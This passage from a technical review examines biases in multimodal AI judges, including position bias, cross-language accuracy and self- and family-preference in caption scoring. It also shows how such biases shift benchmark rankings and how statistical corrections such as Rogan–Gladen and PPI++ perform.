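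Position bias differs between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare text summaries in both orders. Leaving out ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second position, by 273 pairs to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far less affected, favouring the second by 68 pairs to 38. A correction that assumes judges favour the first position would make Claude Haiku's results worse. The same models may behave differently when judging pictures.

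Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on five multimodal judges, using 200 cases from their benchmark, and found that some kept their preferences far more consistently than others. In each case, the judge had to choose between two good responses. This makes the test hard, because order has the most influence when the outputs are similar in quality. Reversing a verdict also does less harm when two answers are nearly equal than when one is wrong. The share of reversed verdicts is therefore difficult to compare between studies. *Looks Right, Works Right* reports a position bias of 23.3% for app screens, and the worst judge of edited images in the study by Huang and colleagues reversed 60.9% of its decisions.

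The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This prevents either output from gaining by its position, but it requires twice as many judgments and doesn't show which output the judge would have chosen without the bias. Under this rule, the worst judge of edited images would pick a winner in fewer than four pairs in ten.

### Judging in other languages

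Nearly all of the tests so far use English. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges in 25 languages. Its benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, has more than 60,000 pairs of answers. About half are translations of VL-RewardBench, the set of difficult cases described earlier, and the rest concern charts. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers, and the pictures are the same in every language.

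In one example, one answer correctly describes a dog tied to a bench, and the other wrongly adds that the bench is inscribed "WATSON BOWL". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer in English, but in French it chose the other and praised the extra detail. This example is not typical of the judge, whose accuracy was slightly higher in French (41.7%) than in English (40.2%).

The table shows some of the judges' accuracy on the translated VL-RewardBench, averaged over both answer orders. The judge had to choose one of two answers, so guessing would give 50%.

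| Judge | English | Average of 25 languages | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 50.1 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 45.0 | 40.1 |

GPT-5 performed almost equally well in every language. Most of the open models did worst in Kazakh, the only language in the set that Laskar and colleagues class as low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training. Scores in widely used languages mostly differed by a few points. Models often did best in English, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in Japanese and Greek.

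Poor translation could produce the same pattern. When Laskar and colleagues used two weaker translation models, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. They point out that the ranking of the judges stayed the same, but this does not show that the gap between Kazakh and English comes from the judges. GPT-5's result is better evidence that it does, because GPT-5 read the same Kazakh text and lost only about one point, so the translations must have kept most of what a judge needs.

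LLaVA-Critic-7B's low score may be due more to formatting errors than to poor judging. Only 69.3% of its outputs were in the required format, and Laskar and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their script could not read it. If the script failed on all of the badly formatted answers, LLaVA-Critic was right in about 71% of the remaining cases, roughly the same as Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers take the low score as a sign that a specially trained judge generalises poorly, but a script that accepted more formats might have led to a different conclusion.

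The choice of prompt and labels may matter more than the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78.6% in English in the study by Laskar and colleagues, but only 56.3% on the same benchmark in the study by Zou and colleagues. The prompt in the first study puts correctness with respect to the image first and warns against unsupported claims, while the prompt in the second lists accuracy among several qualities. Zou and colleagues had also corrected some of the human labels, and the model's settings may have differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole 22-point gap.

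Accuracy on the chart half of the benchmark is harder to interpret because it measures agreement with GPT-5, which supplied the labels. In a sample of 300, at least two of three human annotators agreed with GPT-5's choice 93.5% of the time, so the labels are decent, but a judge that disagrees with GPT-5 for a good reason is still marked wrong.

Laskar and colleagues also measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. This measure can miss the bias. Suppose the right answer comes first in a share p of the pairs. A judge that always chooses the first answer will have an accuracy of p, and of 1 − p when the order is reversed, so the difference is |2p − 1|. If the right answers are evenly divided between the two positions, the difference is zero, even though the judge's choices depend entirely on position.

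InternVL-3.5-2B had a position bias of 55.9 points on the translated VL-RewardBench but only 5.9 on the charts. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 36.4 and 0.9. These gaps may be due to how the right answers were divided between the two positions. A simple preference for one position could produce a difference of 55.9 points only if at least 78% of the right answers were in the same position. If the chart answers are more evenly divided, the same preference would barely affect the measure there. Laskar and colleagues conclude that position bias is usually lower for charts, but confirming this would require the share of verdicts that changed with the order.

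Comparisons between languages avoid this problem, because the same pairs appear in the same positions in every language. Laskar and colleagues compared three families of open models on the translated VL-RewardBench, and in all three the average position bias was higher in other languages than in English.

| Model family | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
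| Gemma-3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

This is plausibly because a judge's verdicts depend more on the order of the answers when it understands them less well. An evaluator who has checked a small open judge for order effects in English should therefore check it again in each language it will be used for.

Extra training can raise accuracy across languages. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on a separate multilingual set of about 100,000 preferences. On the translated VL-RewardBench, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 10 points higher than that of the original model asked to give reasons, and 14 points higher than that of the original asked only for a verdict. They do not report whether the training also reduced the model's position bias.

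## Favouring one's own outputs and model family

*Self-preference bias* means scoring one's own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is harder to isolate than a preference for whichever answer comes first. Swapping two answers changes only their order, but changing which model wrote an answer also changes the answer. A model that gives its own captions an 8 and a rival's a 7 may simply write better captions, so a test has to separate preference from quality.

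### Why simple comparisons fail

The side test in MM-JudgeBias that showed some self-preference has this problem. Lee and colleagues used logged scores from the three models that had both written and judged responses, and compared the scores each model gave its own responses with those it gave the other models' responses.

Of the three models, GPT-5 mini is much stronger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it should score its own responses higher even if it is unbiased. The benchmark also seems to have only one response per question, so the models answered different questions, and some may have had easier ones.

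The same logs could support a better comparison. Suppose GPT-5 mini gives Qwen's responses an average of 6 and Qwen gives them 7.5. Quality and difficulty can't explain the gap, because both judges scored the same responses. Qwen may just be more lenient, which can be checked by comparing the two judges' scores for the other models' responses. If Qwen scores those 1.5 points higher too, it has shown no self-preference.

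Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, turn this idea into a method. They criticise earlier studies that asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's, since its own text could be better. They also criticise a method that rescales scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a model inflates the scores of its own poor outputs but they remain the lowest, the rescaled scores are still 0.

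### How Philautia-Eval works

The method is called Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for the same 4,500 pictures. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with ten human captions as references and once without. Koyama and colleagues rescaled the resulting 1,296,000 scores to run from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt does not name the caption's author, so any preference has to come from the caption itself.

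They average the scores over the pictures and put the averages in a table, with a row for each model as caption writer and a column for each model as judge. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Standardise each column, by subtracting the judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness and in how widely judges spread their scores. DeepSeek-VL2's scores averaged 0.819 and Molmo's 0.490, so the raw averages are not comparable.
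2. Standardise each row of the result in the same way. All the numbers in a row are about the same captions, so this removes differences in caption quality.

If z(i, j) is judge j's score for model i's captions after the first step, the final value is:

s(i, j) = (z(i, j) − mean of row i) / standard deviation of row i

The diagonal value s(i, i) is model i's self-preference score. It is 0 if the model rates its own captions as the average judge does, and positive if it rates them higher.

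A small invented case with three models shows how this works.

| Average score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Captions by B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Captions by C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Judge A's scores have a mean of 0.633 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so its 0.80 becomes 1.34. The first row then reads 1.34, 0.71 and 1.41. That row has a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so A's self-preference score is about 0.58. The full result is:

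| Standardised score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by A | **0.58** | −1.41 | 0.83 |
| Captions by B | −0.30 | **1.35** | −1.05 |
| Captions by C | −0.02 | −1.21 | **1.23** |

All three models favour themselves, but their self-preference scores are misleading about how much. In the first table, each model gives its own captions exactly 0.10 more than the other two judges do, yet these scores are 0.58, 1.35 and 1.23. Judge C even appears to favour A's captions more than A does, although C gave them 0.70 and A gave them 0.80. C overrated its own weak captions, which narrowed the spread of its scores and made its 0.70 for A stand out.

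The score also has a maximum, because no standardised value in a row of n numbers can exceed √(n − 1), which is about 3.3 for twelve judges. A model gets close to this maximum if the other eleven judges agree almost perfectly and it rates its own captions even slightly higher. The score therefore measures how far a self-rating stands out from the other ratings, not how many points it adds.

A simpler calculation, which would preserve the points, is to subtract the row mean and the column mean from the raw average and add back the overall mean. In the invented case, this gives 0.067 for all three models. The result is below 0.10 because the means include each model's rating of its own outputs, but it correctly shows that the three are equally biased.

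Koyama and colleagues report a few raw averages that give some indication of the bias's actual size. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80, compared with 0.761 for all captions. If both figures come from the same setting, the difference is about four points on the 100-point scale, and some of it may be because Gemini's captions were better.

### How strongly the twelve models favoured themselves

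All twelve self-preference scores were positive, with and without references. If the models had no such preference, each score would be positive about half the time, and the chance of all twelve being positive would be roughly 1 in 4,000. The table leaves out Phi-3.5-Vision, which scored 1.26 without references.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
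| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

The self-preference score was lower with human references for four of these models but higher for six, even though references give all the judges the same standard. Koyama and colleagues conclude that references affect the bias and need careful design. However, part of the change may come from the other eleven judges. If references bring them into closer agreement, the same degree of overrating produces a higher score.

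Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest score with references because of one judge, LLaVA-1.5, which rated Qwen's captions so poorly that the standardised value was −3.25, close to the limit. With one value that low, no other value in the row can exceed about 0.95. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen's score rose to 0.93.

GPT-4o therefore has the weakest self-preference when references are present. Without references, its score of 1.08 is close to those of several small open models.

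### Favouring relatives

The rest of the table shows how judges treat other models. Four of the twelve models build on a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. Each can rate the other three, which gives twelve values, and nine of these were positive. Tossing a coin twelve times gives nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this alone is weak evidence. Koyama and colleagues add that nine was the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four models. That makes a family preference more plausible, although they do not say how many other groups had the same count.

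In the LLaVA family, the oldest model, LLaVA-1.5, showed the clearest preference, which was for its successors' captions. Without references, its standardised value was 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT's captions and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision's. LLaVA-NeXT's value for its own captions was 1.09, so LLaVA-1.5 favoured them more than LLaVA-NeXT did.

Some judges favour models outside their own known family. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, and InternVL2.5 favoured LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision. Choosing a judge from a different company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not rule out favouritism.

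A third of the judges build on Qwen. If they favour each other, they inflate the average rating of a Qwen-based model's captions, which makes that model's self-preference look smaller than it is.

### Possible causes

Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges reward text they find probable. A model tends to write captions in words it finds probable, and it still finds them probable when it judges the caption. Earlier studies found that text judges overrate probable text. Related models might assign similar probabilities and so favour each other's captions. This remains a hypothesis, because Koyama and colleagues did not test whether a caption's probability predicts how much a judge overrates it.

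*Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025) offers indirect evidence that models favour their own outputs. Vision-language models scored how faithful their own image descriptions were, first with the image and then without it. The two sets of scores had a moderate positive correlation. This suggests that the scores given with the image partly reflected what sounded plausible, but even a perfect judge would produce some correlation, because plausible sentences are more often true.

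A model may also favour its own captions because it repeats the same mistakes when judging them. Koyama and colleagues publish three examples of self-preference, and in all three the caption misidentifies something in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook wood for beehives, added a beekeeper who wasn't there, and gave its caption the full score of 1.000. DeepSeek-VL2 called a bow a blowgun and gave its caption 0.940. LLaVA-1.5 mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows and gave its caption 0.932. Most of the other judges scored these captions below their own average scores.

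A model that wrongly reports beehives in an image when writing a caption will probably make the same mistake when judging one. It would give the same high score to another model's caption that contained the mistake. In the terms used at the start, this is closer to inability than to bias. It still makes the model a poor judge of its own work, but rewording its captions would not help. Showing each judge its own mistake in another model's words would help distinguish a shared mistake from a preference for familiar wording.

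For text judges, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines two further factors, response style and the data used in the later stages of training. Such factors are hard to separate in the LLaVA models. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector (the component that passes visual information to the language model) and some of its training data. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT also use the same type of image encoder and language models from the same series. Any of these links could explain why LLaVA-1.5 favours its successors. The proprietary models' preferences are even harder to explain because the developers do not disclose how they built the models.

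### What the method cannot detect

Philautia-Eval detects a preference only if it varies between judges. If all twelve judges overrate one model's captions because of their polished style, the second step removes that preference along with real differences in quality, since both raise the whole row. Detecting it would require human ratings of the same captions.

The results also come from a narrow task. A one-sentence caption leaves little room for style, reasoning or formatting, so self-preference could be stronger in long answers. It could be weaker on questions with a clear right answer, where a judge has less discretion. Koyama and colleagues say that their findings do not directly cover tasks such as visual question answering. Most of their judges are also small open models that newer ones outperform.

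### Combining judges

One remedy is to average several judges, so that no single model's preferences decide the score. Koyama and colleagues built POMMS (Panel of MLLM Evaluators) using 26,382 human-rated captions from the Nebula dataset. A selection procedure adds judges one at a time, using a separate part of the dataset, and a simple regression sets each judge's weight.

The table shows results for panels of increasing size. Agreement with humans is Kendall's tau-b, multiplied by 100. It compares the number of caption pairs that a judge and the humans rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders, adjusting for ties. Flickr8k-Expert is a second dataset that was not used to build the panel.

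| Judge or panel | Self-preference score | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 3.03 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| + Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
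| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.42 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

Koyama and colleagues prefer the panel of five because its self-preference score of 0.15 is the closest to zero. This panel agrees with humans slightly better than GPT-4o does on Nebula but worse on Flickr8k-Expert. The panel of three looks like a better choice for most purposes. It agrees with humans more than the panel of five does on both datasets, its self-preference score is well below GPT-4o's, and it needs only three judgments per caption.

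The meaning of the 0.15 is unclear, because the panel writes no captions and so has no diagonal value, and the paper gives no formula for combining the panel's values for the twelve models. The published values average 0.06, but positive and negative ones cancel out. They range from −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision's captions to 0.67 for those of Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. The average absolute value is 0.34, compared with 1.46 for the models judging themselves. The panel therefore reduces the bias, but 0.15 understates how much remains.

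Part of the reduction also comes from how self-preference is measured. The score is a distance from the average judge, and a panel that averages five of the twelve judges will tend to land near that average. A lower score therefore does not show that the panel is closer to the true quality of the captions. Agreement with humans is better evidence of that, and the panel's gains over GPT-4o on agreement are small.

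Adding a judge does not always reduce self-preference. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 together scored higher on it than GPT-4o alone, because InternVL2.5 has the strongest self-preference of all the judges. Averaging one judge's scores across several prompts would probably do little, since the same bias would affect them all.

### Tests on other tasks

Human ratings allow a more direct test because they show which judge is wrong. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score other models' explanations of South Asian memes, and people rated explanations too. With added context, the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.23 and people gave it 4.18. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 3.89 from the judge and 3.95 from people. The judge overrated GPT-5 Mini by much more, giving it 4.32 where people gave 4.00. A second judge, Qwen3-32B, gave 3.27 to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the same family, while people gave it 3.80. Neither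 judge seems to favour its family here. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro never scored its own explanations, so the study didn't test whether it favours them.

Without human ratings, two judges are too few to establish that a judge favours its own model family. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a text study of AI companions, had one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic rate 400 answers from 1 to 5. The OpenAI judge's score minus the Anthropic judge's score was 0.27 points higher on answers from GPT models than on the rest, and 0.18 points lower on answers from Claude models. Each judge therefore scored its own developer's models relatively higher. This pattern fits a family preference, but the OpenAI judge might overrate GPT's answers, the Anthropic judge might underrate them, or the two might have different standards for some feature that those answers share. In Philautia-Eval, the other judges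 provide an imperfect reference point.

A judge may also score pictures from its own developer's image generator. The judge and the generator may be separate models, so the argument about probable words does not directly apply. They could still share training data or reflect their developer's idea of a good picture.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own model family. Three judges answered yes-or-no questions about infographics that ten generators made from 30 prompts. Tang and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not favour Google's generators, because it gave them lower scores than the other two judges did. But Gemini scored all ten generators lower than the other judges did, so its low scores for Google's generators show only that it is a strict judge.

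The relative gaps are more informative. On average, Gemini scored generators 0.09 lower than the mean of the other two judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored Google's Nano Banana Pro 0.03 lower and Google's Nano Banana 0.16 lower, which also averages about 0.09. GPT-5 Mini's score for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 equalled the mean of the other two judges' scores. The conclusion of no favouritism therefore holds, at least for this small sample.

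*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test with newer judges. The generators make a picture that combines elements from several reference images. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered the same checklists about the same pictures. The table shows the proprietary generators' percentage scores.

| Generator | Developer | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
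| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.37 | 2.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.18 | 3.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.41 | 2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.73 | 4.1 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.54 | 2.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.15 | 2.4 |

Gemini is more lenient than the other judge towards every generator, by an average of 3.4 points for Google's generators and 2.4 for OpenAI's. This one-point gap might reflect a family preference, but it is well within the variation seen without any family tie. Gemini's extra leniency differs by 1.8 points between the two ByteDance generators, which are related to neither judge. Gemini also ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 first, ahead of both Google generators.

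*VIF-Bench* (2026), which uses numerical scores instead of checklists, reports a similarly small gap. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 about 0.1 points less than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and gave two Qwen generators 0.2 and 0.3 points less. Compared with Gemini, GPT-5 therefore slightly favoured OpenAI's pictures over Qwen's. But the Qwen pictures also scored much lower, and the two judges may just differ more on weak pictures.

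The MDMR-Bench comparison would not reveal favouritism in the checklists, because both judges used the same ones, written by Gemini 3 Pro. If its questions happen to suit Google's pictures, both judges' scores contain the same advantage. An audit found that only 37 of 2,962 questions were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to answer, but a valid question can still ask about something that one generator does especially well.

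The benchmark also has human answers to 5,924 checklist questions about pictures from Nano Banana Pro and three generators from other developers. These could show whether Gemini 3 Pro wrongly answers "yes" more often for Nano Banana Pro than for the others. The published agreement figures don't show this because they combine all four generators.

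## How judge bias changes benchmark scores and rankings

A benchmark usually ranks systems by their average scores, so a biased judge can still produce the right ranking. The measured gap between two systems, A and B, has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + (bias towards A − bias towards B) + noise

If the judge adds 0.4 points to every score, the gap between A and B stays the same and only the absolute scores are wrong. If it adds 0.4 points to A alone, A gains 0.4 points relative to B. For example, if A deserves 7.0 and B deserves 7.2, the judge gives A 7.4 and B 7.2, which reverses their order.

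A larger test does not correct a ranking that judge bias has reversed, because it reduces only the noise. If bias gives the worse system a false lead of 0.2 points, single scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two systems' scores vary independently, then the standard error of the gap is 0.28 with 100 outputs per system and 0.09 with 1,000. The worse system comes out ahead about 76% of the time in the smaller test and about 99% of the time in the larger one. In the larger test, a lead of 0.2 points is also more than two standard errors from zero, so most researchers would call it significant.

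A judge can apply the same rule to every system and still favour one of them. The judge in *ImagenWorld* was too lenient about visual defects. If people deducted two points for a defect and a judge deducted only half a point, a generator with defects in 30% of its pictures would score an average of 0.45 points higher than people would give it, and one with defects in 10% would score 0.15 points higher. The judge would therefore favour the generator with more defects by 0.3 points.

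### How the mix of cases hides a bias

Validation against human preferences can miss all these problems, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4o was 66% accurate overall, but its accuracy was 85.3% when the fuller answer was right and 26.3% when that answer was wrong. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, its overall accuracy would be about 56%.

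Neither figure shows the effect on a particular model's win rate. Suppose model A always gives fuller answers than model B, and A's answer is better exactly half the time. GPT-4o prefers A in 85.3% of the pairs that A should win and 73.7% of the pairs that it should lose. A's reported win rate is the average of these, about 80%.

More generally, let π be A's true win rate, q₁ the judge's accuracy on pairs that A should win, and q₀ its accuracy on pairs that A should lose. The reported win rate p is:

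p = q₁π + (1 − q₀)(1 − π)

The table applies this to GPT-4o with and without BIRCH, the method that has the judge correct both answers before comparing them.

| A's true win rate | Reported by GPT-4o | Reported by GPT-4o with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 55% |
| 25% | 77% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 72% |
| 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 100% | 85% | 90% |

GPT-4o would declare A the winner even if A lost every single comparison. With BIRCH it would still do so, though only narrowly.

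This is an extreme case, since two models rarely differ so consistently. If A gave the fuller answer in 60% of pairs and the models were otherwise equal, GPT-4o's judgments would give A a 56% win rate, which is still enough to decide a close contest. The human labels behind the two accuracies also contain some errors, which probably exaggerate the effect.

Newer judges have a similar bias toward answers that contain images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of answers to visual reasoning problems, some of which included sketches or other images as part of the reasoning. In pairs where only one answer contained an image, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred that answer, but 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only one. By the same calculation, if a model always added an image and people preferred its answers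 to text-only ones half the time, GPT-5 would pick its answers about 75% of the time. The newer Gemini 3 Pro would pick them about 58% of the time, which is a much smaller bias.

### Correcting the result with human labels

If the judge's two accuracies are known, the equation can be solved for the true win rate:

π = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges, estimating q₀ and q₁ from a human-labelled sample.

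For GPT-4o in the example, the correction divides by 0.853 + 0.263 − 1, or 0.116, so it multiplies any error in the reported win rate by almost nine. With 1,000 comparisons, a reported win rate of 79.5% has a standard error of 1.3 points. The corrected estimate is 50%, with a standard error of 11 points and a 95% interval from about 28% to 72%.

That interval assumes that both accuracies are known exactly. The corrected win rate would be 60% if the estimate of q₀ were three points too high and 33% if it were three points too low. Measuring q₀ to within three points would take roughly 830 human-labelled comparisons that A lost, and labels on that scale would give A's win rate without a judge.

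A better judge makes the corrected win rate much more precise. With BIRCH, the divisor is 0.354 and the standard error falls from 11 points to 4.

The correction also makes strong assumptions. It treats the human labels as correct and the labelled sample as representative, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds that the labelled sample and the test must be independent. Most importantly, the correction assumes that the judge's accuracy depends only on which answer is better, not on which model wrote it.

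Judges that prefer fuller answers violate that last assumption. If a researcher measured GPT-4o's accuracy as 66% on an ordinary mix of pairs and used that figure for both q₀ and q₁, the correction would turn A's reported 79.5% into an estimated true win rate of 140%. That result is obviously impossible, but smaller errors in q₀ and q₁ could produce a wrong estimate that looks believable.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data, although the judges saw only text. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, and two judges marked each answer as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows the estimates of this lead, with 95% intervals for the last two methods.

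| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Both judges put the weaker model first, by margins too large to be explained by chance. The correction with shared error rates made this worse because the judges were much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers. For Mistral Large, the divisor was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma 3, the model from its own family.

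PPI++, the only method to get the direction right, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = average of the human labels + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled ones)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge neither harms nor improves the estimate much. In the example with the fuller answers, 200 human labels plus an unlimited number of GPT-4o verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 204 human labels alone. With BIRCH, the equivalent would be about 237 human labels.

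PPI++ still overstated Gemma 3's lead, and its interval excluded the true value when Mistral Large was the judge. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when a judge is this poor. That seems right, because no formula can recover information that the verdicts do not contain.

### When another judge scores the same systems

The calculations show that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen on real leaderboards. Researchers can check this by giving the same outputs to a second judge, and most who have done so report that the ranking barely changed.

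*DiffSpot* (2026) tests whether models can spot small differences between two versions of a web page. Three judges, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-VL-397B, marked the answers of 13 models to 4,400 cases. Their rankings were identical, and their average accuracy figures differed by at most 1.6 points. In *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark of systems that research a topic and write a report, replacing a GPT judge with Gemini models changed the scores substantially on 70 text-only tasks, but all six systems kept their places. The bias seems to have been roughly equal across the systems, so it cancelled out in the ranking.

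*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) found that editing methods' average ranks differed only slightly whether a GPT model, Qwen3-VL-8B or LLaVA-1.5-7B judged them. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an old and weak judge, so its agreement with the others is a little surprising. However, the comparison averages each method's rank over many kinds of edit, so rises in rank on some kinds would cancel out falls on others.

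*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) found larger changes in ranking. Three judges rescored the same 120 reports from six systems. The leading system stayed first with two of the judges and ranked no lower than second with the other. Across random resamples of the data, the average correlation with the official order was 0.80, 0.89 or 0.95, depending on the judge. With six systems, three swaps between neighbours would produce a correlation of about 0.80. Some of the change in order is sampling noise. Keeping the same judge but dropping one of the three components of the official score changed the order by a similar amount, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94.

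Changing the judge can change the order of generators with similar scores. In the MDMR-Bench results given earlier, Seedream 5.0 ranked fourth of the six proprietary generators with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and sixth with GPT-5.4. The generators ranked fourth to sixth were within 1.3 points of each other under both judges. The top three, which were further apart, kept their order.

A ranking of judges can also depend on which model's verdicts serve as the answer key. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 small open judges on answers about charts, using two answer keys, one from GPT-4o and one from LLaVA-Critic-70B. On captions about trends and statistics, InternLM-XComposer, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-Critic-7B nearly tied for first place by GPT-4o's key, with 69.0% to 69.7%. By LLaVA-Critic-70B's key, the smaller version of that model, LLaVA-Critic-7B, gained the most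 and led with 85.1%, while Qwen2-VL-7B dropped from second to fifth with 70.3%.

The same study is sometimes a poor guide to leaderboards, because the answers came from only two models and the results do not show which one each judge preferred. Two judges that agree on 80% of pairs can produce identical win rates or win rates up to 20 points apart. Two of the 13 judges scored 0%, mostly because they did not follow instructions or produce the required output format.

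A ranking can stay stable when one judge replaces another and still reflect a bias that all the judges share. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the judges agreed with each other well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.55), but the majority of judges barely agreed with the majority of people (0.15). Benchmark designers also have an interest in reporting stable rankings, and those who find unstable ones may change the judge before publishing. The judges in *DiffSpot* also had a fairly narrow task, deciding whether an answer described an equivalent visual effect. Rating the quality of a picture leaves far more room for disagreement.

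### When the comparison is with people

Comparing a judge's ranking with a human ranking can reveal shared biases, but few studies do it. The clearest example is *GenArena*, which ranked seven image-editing models on the same prompts in two ways. One used GPT-4.1's scores for single outputs. The other used pairwise comparisons by Qwen3-VL-8B, converted into Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses as one number per model. It compared both rankings with a human one from LMArena, a website where people choose between two outputs without knowing which models made them.

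| Editing model | Human votes | GPT-4.1, single scores | Qwen3-VL-8B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT Image 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bagel | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Step1X-Edit | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The single scores put 9 of the 21 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the pairwise comparisons put 3. The rank correlation with the human votes is 0.36 for the single scores and 0.86 for the pairwise comparisons. A random ordering of seven models would reach 0.36 or more about one time in five.

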